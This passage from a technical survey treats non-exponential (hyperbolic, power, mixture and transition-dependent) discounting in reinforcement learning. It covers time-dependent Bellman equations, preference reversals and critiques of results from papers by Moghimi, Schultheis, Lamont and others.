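V_t(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + (d(t+1)/d(t)) × (expected V_{t+1}(s′))]

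Earlier, a hyperbolic function had no common factor because its weights restarted at the next step, but here they do not restart. If the ratio d(t+1)/d(t) is always γ, the equation no longer depends on time and becomes the ordinary one. If d is a survival function, the ratio is the chance of surviving one more step.

Suppose an agent acts for four steps, numbered 0 to 3, and weights the rewards on those steps by the hyperbolic discounts 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Whenever it is free, it can do a short job, which gives a reward of 3 on the same step, or start a long job, which earns nothing on that step and 8 on the next. The agent plans backwards from the last step, where the reward for a long job would come too late to count.

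| Step | Factor | Short job | Long job | Value when free | Value when finishing a long job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 3 + 3/4 × 3 = 5.25 | 3/4 × 8 = 6 | 6 | 8 + 3/4 × 3 = 10.25 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 3 + 2/3 × 6 = 7 | 2/3 × 10.25 = 6.83 | 7 | 8 + 2/3 × 6 = 12 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 3 + 1/2 × 7 = 6.5 | 1/2 × 12 = 6 | 6.5 | not possible |

The best plan is two short jobs and then a long one. Under the original weights, its value is 3 + 3/2 + 8/4 = 6.5, as in the table. A naive agent makes the same plan on step 0 but drops it on step 2, when under its restarted weights the long job has a value of 8/2 = 4 and two short jobs have a value of 3 + 3/2 = 4.5. It does four short jobs instead, which have a total value of 6.25 under the original weights.

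Working backwards finds the best policy. Any policy's value at step t is its immediate reward plus the discount factor for that step times what it earns afterwards, which cannot exceed V_{t+1}. So no policy can do better than one that picks the action maximising the sum of immediate reward and discounted V_{t+1}. Moghimi and colleagues prove this for a wider set of objectives, including ones that penalise risk, by having the agent also track the reward it has collected so far.

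An agent that plans with time as part of its state is called time-consistent in a fairly narrow sense: it keeps acting on the preferences it held at the start, which is also described as pre-commitment. At step 2, it takes the long job because the discount weights from step 0 favour it. Nothing in the method justifies using those weights over a fresh set starting at step 2.

### Tasks without a last step

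An endless task has no last step to start from. With exponential discounting, the agent can instead start from any guess about the values and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly. If the guess is wrong by at most e, the error is at most γe after one application, γ²e after two, and so on. An update that shrinks every error by at least a fixed proportion is called a contraction.

With hyperbolic weights the factor tends to 1, so no fixed proportion works for every step. Plain hyperbolic weights also have an infinite sum, which power discounting avoids if its exponent p is above 1. In continuous time, a steady reward of 1 is then worth (1+kt)/(k(p−1)) at time t. For p of 1 or less, Schultheis and colleagues state that the value is infinite whenever rewards have a lower bound. Their proof multiplies an infinite integral by the lowest reward, so it holds only if that reward is positive. For example,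 if every reward is zero, the value is zero under any weights.

The table shows several ways to repair the weights, applied to k = 1. The last column gives the value at step 0 of receiving a reward of 1 at every step.

| Weights | Limit of the factor | Value of a steady reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(1+t) | 1 | infinite |
| 1/(1+t)² | 1 | 1.64 |
| 1/(1+t), with the factor capped at 0.99 | 0.99 | 6.18 |
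| 0.99^t/(1+t) | 0.99 | 4.65 |

The steeper hyperbola makes values finite but does not restore the contraction. Planning may still converge, because a contraction is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. The agent can also ignore rewards beyond the time when the remaining discount weight is negligible, though with a hyperbola that time is far away.

Moghimi and colleagues prefer to restore the contraction by capping the per-step discount factor at γ_tail. With k = 1 and γ_tail = 0.99, the weights are exactly hyperbolic up to step 98 and exponential afterwards. From step 98 on, the agent faces an ordinary problem with a stationary best policy. It can solve that problem first and then work backwards through the earlier steps, using the solution as its starting point because there is no last step. Their other fix, γ_tail^t/(1+kt), rescales the truncated mixture of exponentials from the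 previous section and changes the hyperbola from the beginning.

### Mixtures of exponentials

The best policy can also become stationary without a cap. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1994) studies agents that maximise a sum of discounted rewards, each with its own discount factor. *Mixed Criteria*, also by Feinberg and Shwartz, gives the example of a firm whose computing costs fall at one rate while interest discounts its money at another.

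Every stationary policy, even one that picks actions at random, can fall short of the best policy by a fixed amount. But if there are finitely many states and actions, some best policy depends only on the state and the time, and after a certain step N, it depends only on the state.

This happens because the slowest exponential eventually outweighs the others. For example, suppose an agent with the previous section's mixture, which puts equal weights on γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in four steps. Waiting is worth 1.312 under γ = 0.9 alone, a gain of 0.312, but 0.125 under γ = 0.5 alone, a loss of 0.875. If the choice comes at step n instead of step 0, the loss is weighted (0.5/0.9)^n times as heavily relative to the gain.

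| Step at which the choice comes | Gain from waiting | Relative loss | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.312 | 0.875 | take 1 |
| 1 | 0.312 | 0.486 | take 1 |
| 2 | 0.312 | 0.270 | wait for 2 |
| 3 | 0.312 | 0.150 | wait for 2 |

So N is 2 here. In general, the algorithm in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) looks for the smallest loss that a single wrong action can cause under the largest discount factor. From step N on, the other components together cannot make up for that loss, so the agent must choose among the actions that are best for the largest factor. If several are equally good, the second-largest factor decides between them, and so on. The agent then plans backwards from step N. With infinitely many states or actions, the smallest loss may be zero, in which case there is no such N.

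Carmon also describes how to turn such a problem into an ordinary one. If d(n) = γ^n × g(n) and g stays bounded, the agent can discount by γ and treat g(n) × r as the reward at step n. The usual convergence argument then applies, with time as part of the state. This works for 0.99^n/(1+n) but not for power functions, which fall more slowly than any exponential.

It is harder to determine whether the policy eventually becomes stationary. *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* (Carmon and Shwartz, 2008) extends the theorem to infinite sums of exponentials, provided there is a largest discount factor and the sum converges absolutely from some step on. Any such function is asymptotically proportional to a single exponential. Hyperbolic weights are not, and neither is γ^t/(1+t), because dividing it by γ^t leaves 1/(1+t), which shrinks to zero.

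Outside this class, an optimal policy may have to depend on time forever. In one example, the discount weights are exponential but doubled at every sixth step. The agent can repeatedly take a reward of 3 and be free again two steps later, or take a reward of 4 and be free again four steps later. With γ = 1/2 the weights never rise, yet the best policy is to alternate between the two rewards, which leaves the agent free at every doubled step. Alternating is worth 8.32, compared with 8.27 for always taking the 4 and 7.05 for always taking the 3.

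### The continuous-time version

Schultheis and colleagues let the steps shrink to zero. The one-step factor then becomes a hazard rate, and the Bellman equation becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the standard equation of optimal control:

(hazard rate at t) × V(x, t) = max over actions of [reward rate + expected rate of change of V]

The value V changes because the state x moves, partly at random, and because time passes. Under a constant hazard rate, the passage of time has no effect of its own. With power discounting, the hazard rate is pk/(1+kt), which falls over time. For p = 3, k = 1 and a steady reward of 1, the hazard rate is 3/(1+t) and the value is (1+t)/2. Their product is 1.5, which equals the reward rate of 1 plus the value's growth rate of 0.5.

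Few problems have such a neat solution, so the researchers train a neural network to approximate V:

1. Draw 10,000 random states and times.
2. Compute the network's value at each, along with the derivatives the equation needs.
3. Measure how far the two sides of the equation differ, and adjust the network to reduce the squared difference.
4. Repeat, 100,000 times or more.

The equation can have several solutions, and the network might find the wrong one. To avoid this, training starts with a very short-sighted agent by adding 50 to p, then lowers p to its intended value over the first 50,000 rounds.

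In one of the two test problems, a person receives a steady income and can spend it, for a reward rate of 0.1, or put it in a bank account that pays interest as reward. The learned policy spends at first and invests later because the value of adding a unit to the account grows with time. In a simplified version with a constant interest rate of 0.5 and no account limit, that value is 0.5 × (1+t)/2. After t = 3, this exceeds the reward of 1 from spending the unit. An exponential agent with a constant hazard rate of 3 values the same unit at 0.5/3, or about 0.17, so it never invests.

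In the other problem, a point on a line can move right to a nearby small reward or left to a distant large one. It goes right, stays there for a while, and crosses to the large reward once the danger has probably passed. The paper describes both changes as preference reversals, but both are part of the agent's plan from the start.

The method needs a known model of the environment and a finite set of actions, and Schultheis and colleagues expect it to converge slowly when the state space is large.

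### Time-dependent weights on many discount factors

Moghimi and colleagues apply the same idea to deep reinforcement learning, where the agent has no model and learns from experience. They keep the network of Fedus and colleagues, with one head for each γ, and add the time step as an input. The weights on the heads also change. If head i has weight w_i at the start, at step t it has the weight

w_i × γ_i^t, divided by the sum of these products over all heads

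The factor γ_i^t is the discount that head i would have applied over the t steps already taken. It shrinks faster for heads with a low γ, so they lose influence as t grows. In the mixture of 0.5 and 0.9, the 0.9 head's share of the weight rises from 50% at step 0 to 76% at step 2.

At each update, the agent finds the next action that maximises the weighted total and trains every head on that action. All heads therefore estimate the value of the same policy, which avoids the overestimates that occur when each head is trained separately by Q-learning. Because w_i × γ_i^(t+1) is head i's unscaled weight at the next step, the weighted total satisfies the time-dependent Bellman equation exactly for the approximate discount function. With finitely many heads, the one-step factor tends to the largest γ as t grows, so tasks that never end cause no difficulty. If states and actions are also finite,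 Feinberg and Shwartz's theorem applies.

The approximation still has to be accurate enough to find the true best plan. In three hyperbolic test cases on a small grid, it did so in one case with three heads, in two with six, and in all three with ten.

### The Atari results

The larger test covered 50 Atari games, with three runs per game. Each run lasted 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual length. The agents had ten heads, k = 0.05 and a maximum γ of 0.999. The researchers left out five especially hard games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

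| Compared with | Games in which the time-dependent agent scored higher | Mean gain | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no time input | 39 of 50 | 39.9% | 18.1% |
| Fixed weights, with time input | 33 of 50 | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| Same heads, acting on the largest γ, no time input | 36 of 50 | not reported | 17.0% |
| Single γ = 0.99, no time input | 40 of 50 | not reported | 51.3% |

The headline result is the comparison with fixed weights and no time input, but the control below it is more informative. When both agents receive the time as input, the median gain is less than half as large. The time input probably helps by itself, perhaps because it indicates how far a game has progressed.

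It is also unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from consistency. The published settings imply that the fixed-weight agent always values a reward of 1 at every step at roughly 50. The time-dependent agent starts at the same value but reaches about 500 after 1,000 steps, as its weight moves to the heads with a high γ. The comparison uses the reward collected in the game, not hyperbolic return. The time-dependent agent's longer horizon could increase that reward whether or not it kept to a plan.

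The agent that acts on the largest γ is farsighted throughout, and it still lost in 36 games. But it did not receive the time as an input, so this comparison cannot separate the two explanations either. The natural control, a farsighted exponential agent that does receive the time, is missing. The reported scores also use clipped rewards, which limit how much any single event counts, so they may differ from ordinary game scores.

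### When adding time is not enough

Anchored weights always give a Bellman equation, but a designer may want an agent whose weights restart, for instance to model a person. In *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, presented at ICML, Ko and Huh (2026) sort discount functions by the planning methods they allow. They write D(s, t) for the weight the agent gives at time s to a reward at time t, and call D multiplicative if D(s, t) = D(s, u) × D(u, t) for every u between s and t.

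| | Depends only on the delay | Depends on the date as well |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | exponential | anchored weights, such as survival probabilities |
| Not multiplicative | sliding hyperbolic | hyperbolic, with a k that varies with the date of the decision |

Sliding hyperbolic weights with k = 1 are not multiplicative, since D(0, 2) is 1/3 while D(0, 1) × D(1, 2) is 1/4. Multiplicativity is another form of Lattimore and Hutter's condition. It implies D(u, t) = D(0, t)/D(0, u), so the weights at time u are the original weights multiplied by a constant. In the multiplicative case, as Ko and Huh note, Bellman-style recursions still hold, and the agent only has to include the time in its state. Ko and Huh therefore overstate the point in their abstract when they write that these recursions collapse under non-exponential discounting.

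Their own method builds on Pontryagin's maximum principle and does not use a value function. The principle, a result from the 1950s and 1960s, describes a best course of action through the marginal value of the state, which is how much the return would rise if the state changed slightly. A neural network first learns a rough policy from simulated runs. To choose an action, the program then simulates many runs from the current state under that policy, discounting from the current moment, and averages the marginal values. It picks the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the marginal value of the action's effect on the state.

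With multiplicative weights, this method approximates the committed agent's best policy. With the other weights, it approximates an equilibrium among successive selves, because the program chooses only the present action and takes later behaviour as given. Ko and Huh call both results time-consistent, so their term also covers sophisticated agents that are not bound by any earlier preferences.

Tests of the method used problems with known solutions and measured the average or total error in the chosen actions. PPO, in the last column, is a widely used learning method that has no access to the simulator's derivatives.

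| Problem | Full method | Rough policy alone | Best equation-based solver | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering to a target, survival weights | 0.015 | 0.038 | 0.195 | 0.251 |
| Spending from savings, sliding hyperbolic | 0.003 | 0.232 | 0.064 | 0.466 |
| Using up a resource, k changing steadily | 0.006 | 0.115 | 0.264 | 0.268 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the second stage, especially in the savings problem, where the rough policy alone does worse than the equation-based solver. The method requires a differentiable simulator, or a learned model that serves as one, so it suits smooth problems in finance and control better than Atari, where Moghimi and colleagues could learn only from the agent's experience.

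## Whether agents with non-exponential discounting reverse their preferences

Whether an agent reverses its preferences depends on the shape of its discount function, how it plans, and what counts as a reversal. Psychologists adopted the hyperbolic curve to explain why people don't keep to their plans, but a committed agent with hyperbolic weights does keep to its plan.

Researchers use "preference reversal" to mean several things. An agent may treat near and distant offers differently. It may abandon a plan, for example by intending to wait for a reward of 110 on day 31 and then taking 100 on day 30. Or it may carry out a plan that includes a change of course, such as collecting small rewards early and a large one later. Only abandoning a plan is inconsistent, and a questionnaire that a person or language model completes in one sitting cannot show this happening.

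| Agent | Treats near and distant offers differently | Abandons plans | May need to know the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | no | no | no |
| Committed hyperbolic | yes | no | yes |
| Naive hyperbolic | yes | yes | no |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | yes | no | no, if the task always ends |

The sophisticated agent does take the 100 on day 30, but it expected to.

### Whether a stationary policy can reverse

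The last column of the table contradicts a claim in two of the main papers on the subject. Schultheis and colleagues object that Fedus and colleagues' agent, which acts on an average of exponentially discounted values, cannot model preference reversals over time because its policy is static. Moghimi and colleagues repeat the objection and call such a policy "structurally incapable" of modeling these reversals.

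But a stationary policy's state must include the number of days until each reward, because otherwise the state would not determine what happens next. Suppose an agent with sliding hyperbolic weights and k = 0.2 is offered 100 or 110. Its best rule is to pick the 110 if the 100 is more than five days away and the 100 if it is closer. This rule depends only on the remaining delay, which is part of the state, so a stationary policy can treat near and distant offers differently.

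A hyperbolic agent can also abandon a plan. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, by Skalse and Abate, gives the example of a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and the benefit on the step after that is 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive agent joins and then goes home, ending with a reward of −1. A committed agent joins and exercises, and a sophisticated one never joins. The naive agent's policy is stationary, since it joins whenever it is at the start and goes home whenever it is at the gym.

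Skalse and Abate prove that every episodic task with finitely many states and actions has a stationary naive policy. A committed agent, however, may need a policy that depends on the time. For example, suppose an agent must choose between 100 now and 110 one step later, and chance determines whether it reaches this choice on step 1 or step 10. If rewards are discounted from step 0 with k = 0.2, the two rewards are worth 83.3 and 78.6 when the choice comes on step 1, but 33.3 and 34.4 when it comes on step 10. The committed agent should therefore take the 100 on step 1 and wait on step 10, although the state is the same. Knowing the time thus helps an agent avoid reversals.

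The agent of Fedus and colleagues would reverse its preference at the gym, assuming perfect estimates. With k = 1, its heads have values of γ spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the start, heads with γ above 8/15 calculate the value of joining as if the agent will exercise, and the others as if it will go home. The average over all heads is 1.76, so the agent joins. At the gym, each head calculates the value of exercising as −16 + 30γ. This averages −1, so the agent goes home.

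The critics are right that in the bank account problem of Schultheis and colleagues, a policy based only on the balance and the interest rate cannot make the planned switch from spending to investing. But that switch reflects growing patience, whereas the pigeons and people in the classic experiments became less patient as a reward approached.

### An agent that always starts tomorrow

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested whether an implemented agent would abandon its own plans. The agent knows its environment completely. At every step it can either take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which it receives on the sixth consecutive step of work. If it takes a 4 before then, it has to start the work again.

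The agent planned ten steps ahead, or seven with power discounting, using a tree search that simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. Each run lasted 200 steps. The researchers recorded the plan at every step and counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

They found no inconsistent actions with exponential discounting, for γ from 0.1 to 1, or with anchored power discounting. With hyperbolic discounting, they tried values of k from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2 and found inconsistency only at k = 1.8, where all 200 actions departed from the agent's previous plan. At every step, the agent planned to take one more reward of 4 and then work for the reward of 1,000. It collected 792, while an agent that always worked for the large reward collected 33,000.

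The agent postpones work endlessly, as in Lattimore and Hutter's waiting problem, but the numbers don't follow from the published formula. With k = 1.8, a reward five steps away has weight 1/(1 + 1.8×5) = 1/10, so the 1,000 is worth 100 to an agent that starts work at once. If the agent takes a reward of 4 first, the 1,000 is worth 1,000/11.8 = 84.7, and the total is 88.7. The table also adds the few rewards of 4 that fit into the rest of the ten steps.

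| k | Start now | Take one 4, then start | Take only 4s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168.6 | 148.2 | 11.7 |
| 1.8 | 101.1 | 89.5 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 57.1 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 19.8 | 20.5 | 5.1 |

Postponing by one step is better when

4 + 1000/(1+6k) > 1000/(1+5k) + 4/(1+6k)

which simplifies to k > 976/120, or about 8.13. That is far outside the range tested. The definition in the paper can also be read as placing the present reward one step away, and in that case postponing is never better, whatever k is. Nor is it ever best to take only 4s, although that is the plan Lamont and colleagues report for their short-sighted hyperbolic agents.

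Two versions of the work also differ on the direction of the effect. In the full paper, the agent works for the large reward when k is above 1.8, which would mean that steeper discounting makes it more patient. In the conference version, Lamont and colleagues report that it does so when k is below 1.8. The conference result agrees with the formula, so the full paper probably has the inequality reversed. That would not explain why the threshold is 1.8 instead of 8.13.

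The other agents were also less patient than their formulas imply. With γ = 0.4, the exponential agent took only 4s, which is worth 6.7, although working for the 1,000 is worth 10.3. The power agent took 4s for about 100 steps before working for the large reward, and Lamont and colleagues attribute the change to its growing horizon. But by the published weights, starting work on step 1 is already worth 164, compared with 10 for taking only 4s.

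One possible cause is the search. Reaching the 1,000 requires the right action six times in a row, and simulated runs that include a wrong action may lower the estimated value of starting. Lamont and colleagues attribute erratic behaviour at γ = 0.5 to the search, and warn that other versions of the program may need different search settings to reproduce the hyperbolic results. The code is part of Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, a public platform for simulating such agents. There are only 1,024 possible ten-step plans, so a program could check them all to determine whether the search is responsible.

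The count of broken plans is also limited because it compares each action only with the plan from one step earlier. At the start, a patient exponential agent plans six steps of work followed by four 4s, because the next 1,000 lies beyond the ten steps it looks ahead. Two steps later that reward is within range, and the agent drops the 4s from its plan. Lamont and colleagues chose the comparison to avoid counting such effects of the cut-off, so a plan can change even when the count is zero.

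Even so, the phenomenon they describe is real. At k = 10, the formula gives exactly the plan they observed, which is to take one 4 and then start work, and the agent would make the same plan again at every step.

### Learning to give up a choice

An agent that reverses its preferences can benefit from precommitment, or giving up an option in advance. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, describe simulations from 2010 that tested whether learning agents discover precommitment. The agent first chooses between two paths. One leads to a choice between a small, early reward and a large, late one, and the other leads only to the large one.

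Suppose that k = 1 and that in six steps the agent will choose between receiving 100 immediately and 150 one step later. On arrival, the 150 is worth 75, so the agent takes the 100. Six steps earlier, the 100 is worth 100/7, or 14.3, and the 150 is worth 150/8, or 18.8. The agent prefers the 150 at that point, so it should take the path that commits it to the 150.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish compared four ways of adding hyperbolic discounting to temporal-difference learning, and only their own model, which is made up of many micro-agents, precommitted. The other three discount hyperbolically only over a single transition or when there is no choice to make. Their discounting restarts at each transition, so the reward that looks better at the later choice also looks better from the beginning.

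This result depends on training every micro-agent on the action that won the vote, so that they all learn that the path with the choice leads to the 100. With Q-learning, micro-agents with γ above 2/3 would instead value that path as if it led to the 150. Its average value over all micro-agents would be 18.85, slightly more than the 18.75 for the path without the choice. The agent would therefore take the path with the choice and then choose the 100.

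The micro-agents precommit without explicitly predicting that their preferences will reverse, because they have learned from experience what each choice leads to. Kurth-Nelson and Redish leave open whether people precommit this way or by foreseeing their own impulsiveness.

Precommitment also depends on details of the discount curve that a single fitted k does not capture. Kurth-Nelson and Redish describe two people whose answers to questions about money both fit a hyperbola with k of about 1 per day. Using each person's measured curve, they predict that one would avoid precommitment and the other would seek it, for the same rewards of 100 and 150 dollars. The predictions differ because the two curves fall at different rates at long delays.

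They also predict that the most impulsive agents will have the strongest preference for precommitment, provided that the later choice is far enough away. This is harder to accept, because for exact hyperbolas with the same rewards and delays, a higher k always makes the late reward worth less relative to the early one. In the example, the 150 is initially worth 1.31 times as much as the 100 if k = 1, and 1.29 times if k = 5. The prediction presumably depends on details of the simulations.

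### Saving for two goals

Moghimi and colleagues present a more realistic experiment as evidence of preference reversals. An agent starts with a wealth of 100 and picks one of 15 investment portfolios in each period. Halfway through, it can spend 100 on an early goal, and at the end it can spend 150 on a late one. The most informative version has 30 periods, with a reward of 1,000 for the early goal and 2,000 for the late one.

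| Discounting | Weight of late goal relative to early | Met early goal | Met late goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 0.86 | 27.5% | 69.8% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.70 | 43.8% | 58.7% |

The hyperbolic agent buys the early goal much more often. Moghimi and colleagues attribute this to impatience and preference reversals, and conclude that an exponential agent does not capture the reversals.

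The experiment shows only that the hyperbolic agent is impatient. The agent can receive rewards on just two dates, so its best policy depends only on how much it values a reward on the late date relative to the same reward on the early one. For the hyperbolic agent, this ratio is (1 + 0.05×15)/(1 + 0.05×30), or 0.70. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9765 has the same ratio, since 0.9765^15 is also 0.70, and therefore the same best policy. The exponential agent with γ = 0.99 used for comparison is more patient.

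The agent in the experiment is also committed, so it cannot abandon a plan. Skipping the early goal gives up 1,000 for a better chance of 2,000. With a relative weight of 0.70, this is worthwhile if it raises the chance of meeting the late goal by more than 71 percentage points. A naive agent would make the same plan at the start, but its weights would restart in period 15, when the late goal would have a weight of 1/1.75, or 0.57. Saving would then require an increase of more than 87.5 points. If the increase were 80 points, the naive agent would plan to save and then spend the money, so an experiment with that agent could show a reversal.

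### What behaviour reveals about discounting

Someone who watched only the purchases could also mistake an agent's caution for impatience. Moghimi and colleagues trained other agents to optimize only for the worst tenth of outcomes. In a ten-period version with the same rewards, such an agent met the early goal 98.6% of the time, even though it did not discount future rewards.

Even a true reversal does not prove that an agent discounts hyperbolically. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes how two decision systems with the same discount rate can produce a reversal. For example, a person plans to avoid biscuits, but seeing the biscuit tin triggers a learned habit that makes eating one more attractive. Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, offer bounded rationality as another explanation for short-term bias.

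Conversely, a hyperbolic agent can behave just as an exponential agent would. In the gym example, the sophisticated hyperbolic agent never joins, as an exponential agent with γ below 0.59 would not. The committed hyperbolic agent joins and exercises, as an exponential agent with γ above 0.59 would. An observer who knows the rewards can rule out exponential discounting only for the naive agent, which joins and then goes home.

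Schultheis and colleagues developed a method for estimating a discount function when the rewards are known. It uses the moments when a person switches from one action to another, because at those moments both actions should be equally valuable. For a given set of discount function parameters, the method calculates the difference between the two actions' values at each observed switch, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared differences. In two simulated problems with noise added to the switching times, the adjustments mostly pointed towards the true parameters.

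In a simplified version of their bank account problem, with power discounting, a constant interest rate i and no account limit, the agent switches from spending to investing at time (p−1)/i − 1/k. If i = 0.5, an agent with p = 3 and k = 1 switches at time 3, but so does one with p = 2.75 and k = 2. A single switch therefore cannot identify both parameters. At an interest rate of 0.25, the agents switch at times 7 and 6.5, so the observer could tell them apart by seeing when they switch at both rates.

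The method assumes that the person is committed. A naive agent with p = 3 and k = 1 would always plan to start investing three units of time later and never do so, so the observer would have no switches to analyse, even though the agent has the same discount function as a committed one.

### What behaviour reveals about rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning usually aims to infer what an agent wants from what it does. Even with unlimited data, more than one set of rewards can fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate study how serious this ambiguity is when the observed agent does not discount exponentially. They consider naive, committed and sophisticated agents that sometimes make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones.

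For example, suppose an agent with k = 1 can either end the task with no reward or enter a two-step deal, and the observer infers from the agent's choices that it values the deal at 1. The deal might give rewards of −1 now and 4 on the next step, since −1 + 4/2 = 1. It could also give rewards of 3 now and −4 on the next step, since 3 − 4/2 = 1. An assistant that plans with γ = 0.9 would value the deal at 2.6 in the first case and −0.6 in the second, so the observer can't tell from the inferred value whether the assistant should accept it.

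Only γ = 0.5 avoids the problem here, because it gives the next step the same weight as the hyperbolic function. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. If two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away, then in nearly every episodic environment, an agent's behaviour under one function doesn't determine its rewards precisely enough to predict behaviour under the other. If the functions agree for one step but differ later, the same thing still happens in some environments.

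The result concerns what an observer can learn from one environment. Seeing the same agent accept or refuse deals with different delays would rule out some candidates, and researchers have already studied how to combine environments for exponential agents. An observer also does not always need to know the exact rewards, because any rewards that fit the agent's behaviour are enough to predict what it will do in the same environment.

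### Modelling a hyperbolic person as exponential

An assistant that tries to help people reach their goals also needs a model of how they discount. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) examine when a simple exponential model is enough in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*. In their setup, a person can pursue a goal worth 1, such as doing physical therapy, or a nearer distraction worth less. The assistant can send a message that makes the person more farsighted for one step. Failing to send a necessary message is worse than sending an unnecessary one.

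Moore and colleagues recommend γ = 1/(1+k), the hyperbolic function's lowest ratio, which occurs at the first step of delay. An exponential agent with that ratio at every step is at least as impatient as the hyperbolic person, so it prefers the distraction whenever the person does. Moore and colleagues prove that an assistant that models the person this way never misses a necessary message in deterministic environments without negative rewards along the way, provided it assumes that messages make people fully patient.

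Take a person with k = 1 who can have a distraction worth 0.6 immediately or reach a goal worth 1 one step later. They value the goal at 1/2 = 0.5, so they will choose the distraction unless the assistant sends a message. A model with γ = 0.5 predicts this correctly, but a model with γ = 0.7 values the goal at 0.7, so an assistant using it sends nothing. If both rewards are four steps further away, the person values the distraction at 0.6/5 = 0.12 and the goal at 1/6 = 0.17, so they need no help. The model with γ = 0.5 still predicts that they will choose the distraction, so the assistant sends an unnecessary message.

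Moore and colleagues then simulated people with hyperbolic discounting in 1,000 random environments that the assistant had to learn as it went. The assistant did better with the exponential model with γ = 1/(1+k) than with a hyperbolic model with the correct k. The hyperbolic model predicted people's values more accurately, but its remaining errors caused the assistant to miss more necessary messages. When the assistant knew the environment in advance, the hyperbolic model did as well as a perfect one, so its weakness was in handling uncertainty about the environment.

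The comparison also favours the exponential model in other ways. The exponential model used the greatest possible effect of messages, while the hyperbolic model used their true effect, so part of the difference may come from overestimating that effect. Every episode began in a state where sending a message was the right choice, which favours a model that sends messages more readily. The hyperbolic model also averaged the best values for each γ, and those values may come from different plans.

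Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they left out preference reversals because their simulated people do not replan. An exponential model is likely to do more harm when people do replan. For example, a sophisticated person would pay for a lock that forces them to wait for a larger reward. An exponential model predicts that the lock is useless, so an assistant using this model has no reason to offer one.

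## Discount factors that depend on the state or the transition

The discount functions so far weight a reward by when it arrives. The weight can instead depend on the transitions the agent makes on the way to the reward. Each transition from state s through action a to the next state s′ has its own discount factor γ(s, a, s′), and a later reward's weight is the product of the factors along the way. Agents that discount this way still keep to their plans, and some standard axioms about rational preferences lead to discounting of nearly this form.

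### One factor for each transition

Suppose an agent can reach the same reward by two routes. The long route takes ten steps, each with a discount factor of 0.99, so the reward keeps 0.99^10, or 90%, of its value. The short route takes three steps, two with a factor of 0.99 and one with a factor of 0.8, so the reward keeps 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.8, or 78%. The agent therefore takes the long route. If every step had the same discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent would take the short route, because γ^3 is greater than γ^10.

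The 0.8 could represent a 20% risk of losing everything that follows, or just a preference. A designer could also keep γ = 0.99 everywhere and add a penalty for the bad stretch, but the penalty would have to grow with the reward. To make the long route better, the penalty's present value would have to be about 0.066 if the reward is 1, and 6.6 if the reward is 100.

The Bellman equation needs only one change, which is to move the factor inside the expectation:

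V(s) = max over actions a of the expected value of [r + γ(s, a, s′) × V(s′)]

When the agent arrives in s′, the weights of all later rewards on every path from there are divided by the same number, γ(s, a, s′). The ranking of those paths therefore stays the same, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires. Suppose the agent must choose between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31, and the step between those days has a factor of 0.85. On day 30 it prefers the 100, because the 110 is worth only 93.5, but it already had that preference on day 0. A sliding hyperbolic agent can reverse its preference as day 30 approaches, because it always discounts the next step most steeply.

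Economists often let discounting vary with the state. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) treats the discount factor as a state variable, with its own rule for how it changes.

### Ending an episode with a factor of zero

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) uses discount factors that depend on the transition to describe episodic and continuing tasks in the same way. The environment consists only of states, actions and transition probabilities. The task adds rewards, discount factors and a measure of how much each state matters, so several tasks can share one environment.

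White's example is a chain of three states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and moving right from the third state completes the task and returns the agent to the first. White gives this final transition a discount factor of 0 and every other transition a factor of 1. Moving right from the third state is then worth −1 + 0 × V(first state) = −1, and the three states are worth −3, −2 and −1. Programmers usually represent the end of an episode with an extra state that the agent never leaves, then restart the agent by hand. White's method needs neither the extra state nor the restart, and the same learning program works for a continuing task.

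The discount factor has to depend on the transition. If the designer gives a factor of 0 to every arrival in the first state, moving left from the second state also seems to end the task. That move looks worth −1, while moving right is worth −2, so the agent turns back. Adding states between the original ones can fix this, but a task with n states and m actions may need up to mn² of them, which is 18 for this chain.

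Discount factors can also be small but nonzero. White tested this with a simulated taxi that collects a passenger and is penalized for turns, more heavily with the passenger on board. With a factor of 0 on the pickup, the taxi made few turns on its way to the passenger but ignored which way it would face afterwards, and its total reward was −8. With a factor of 0.1, it took the later turns into account and its total reward was −7.7. White compares the trips by their total reward, so the factor of 0.1 is a way to get good behaviour and does not measure how much the second half of the trip matters.

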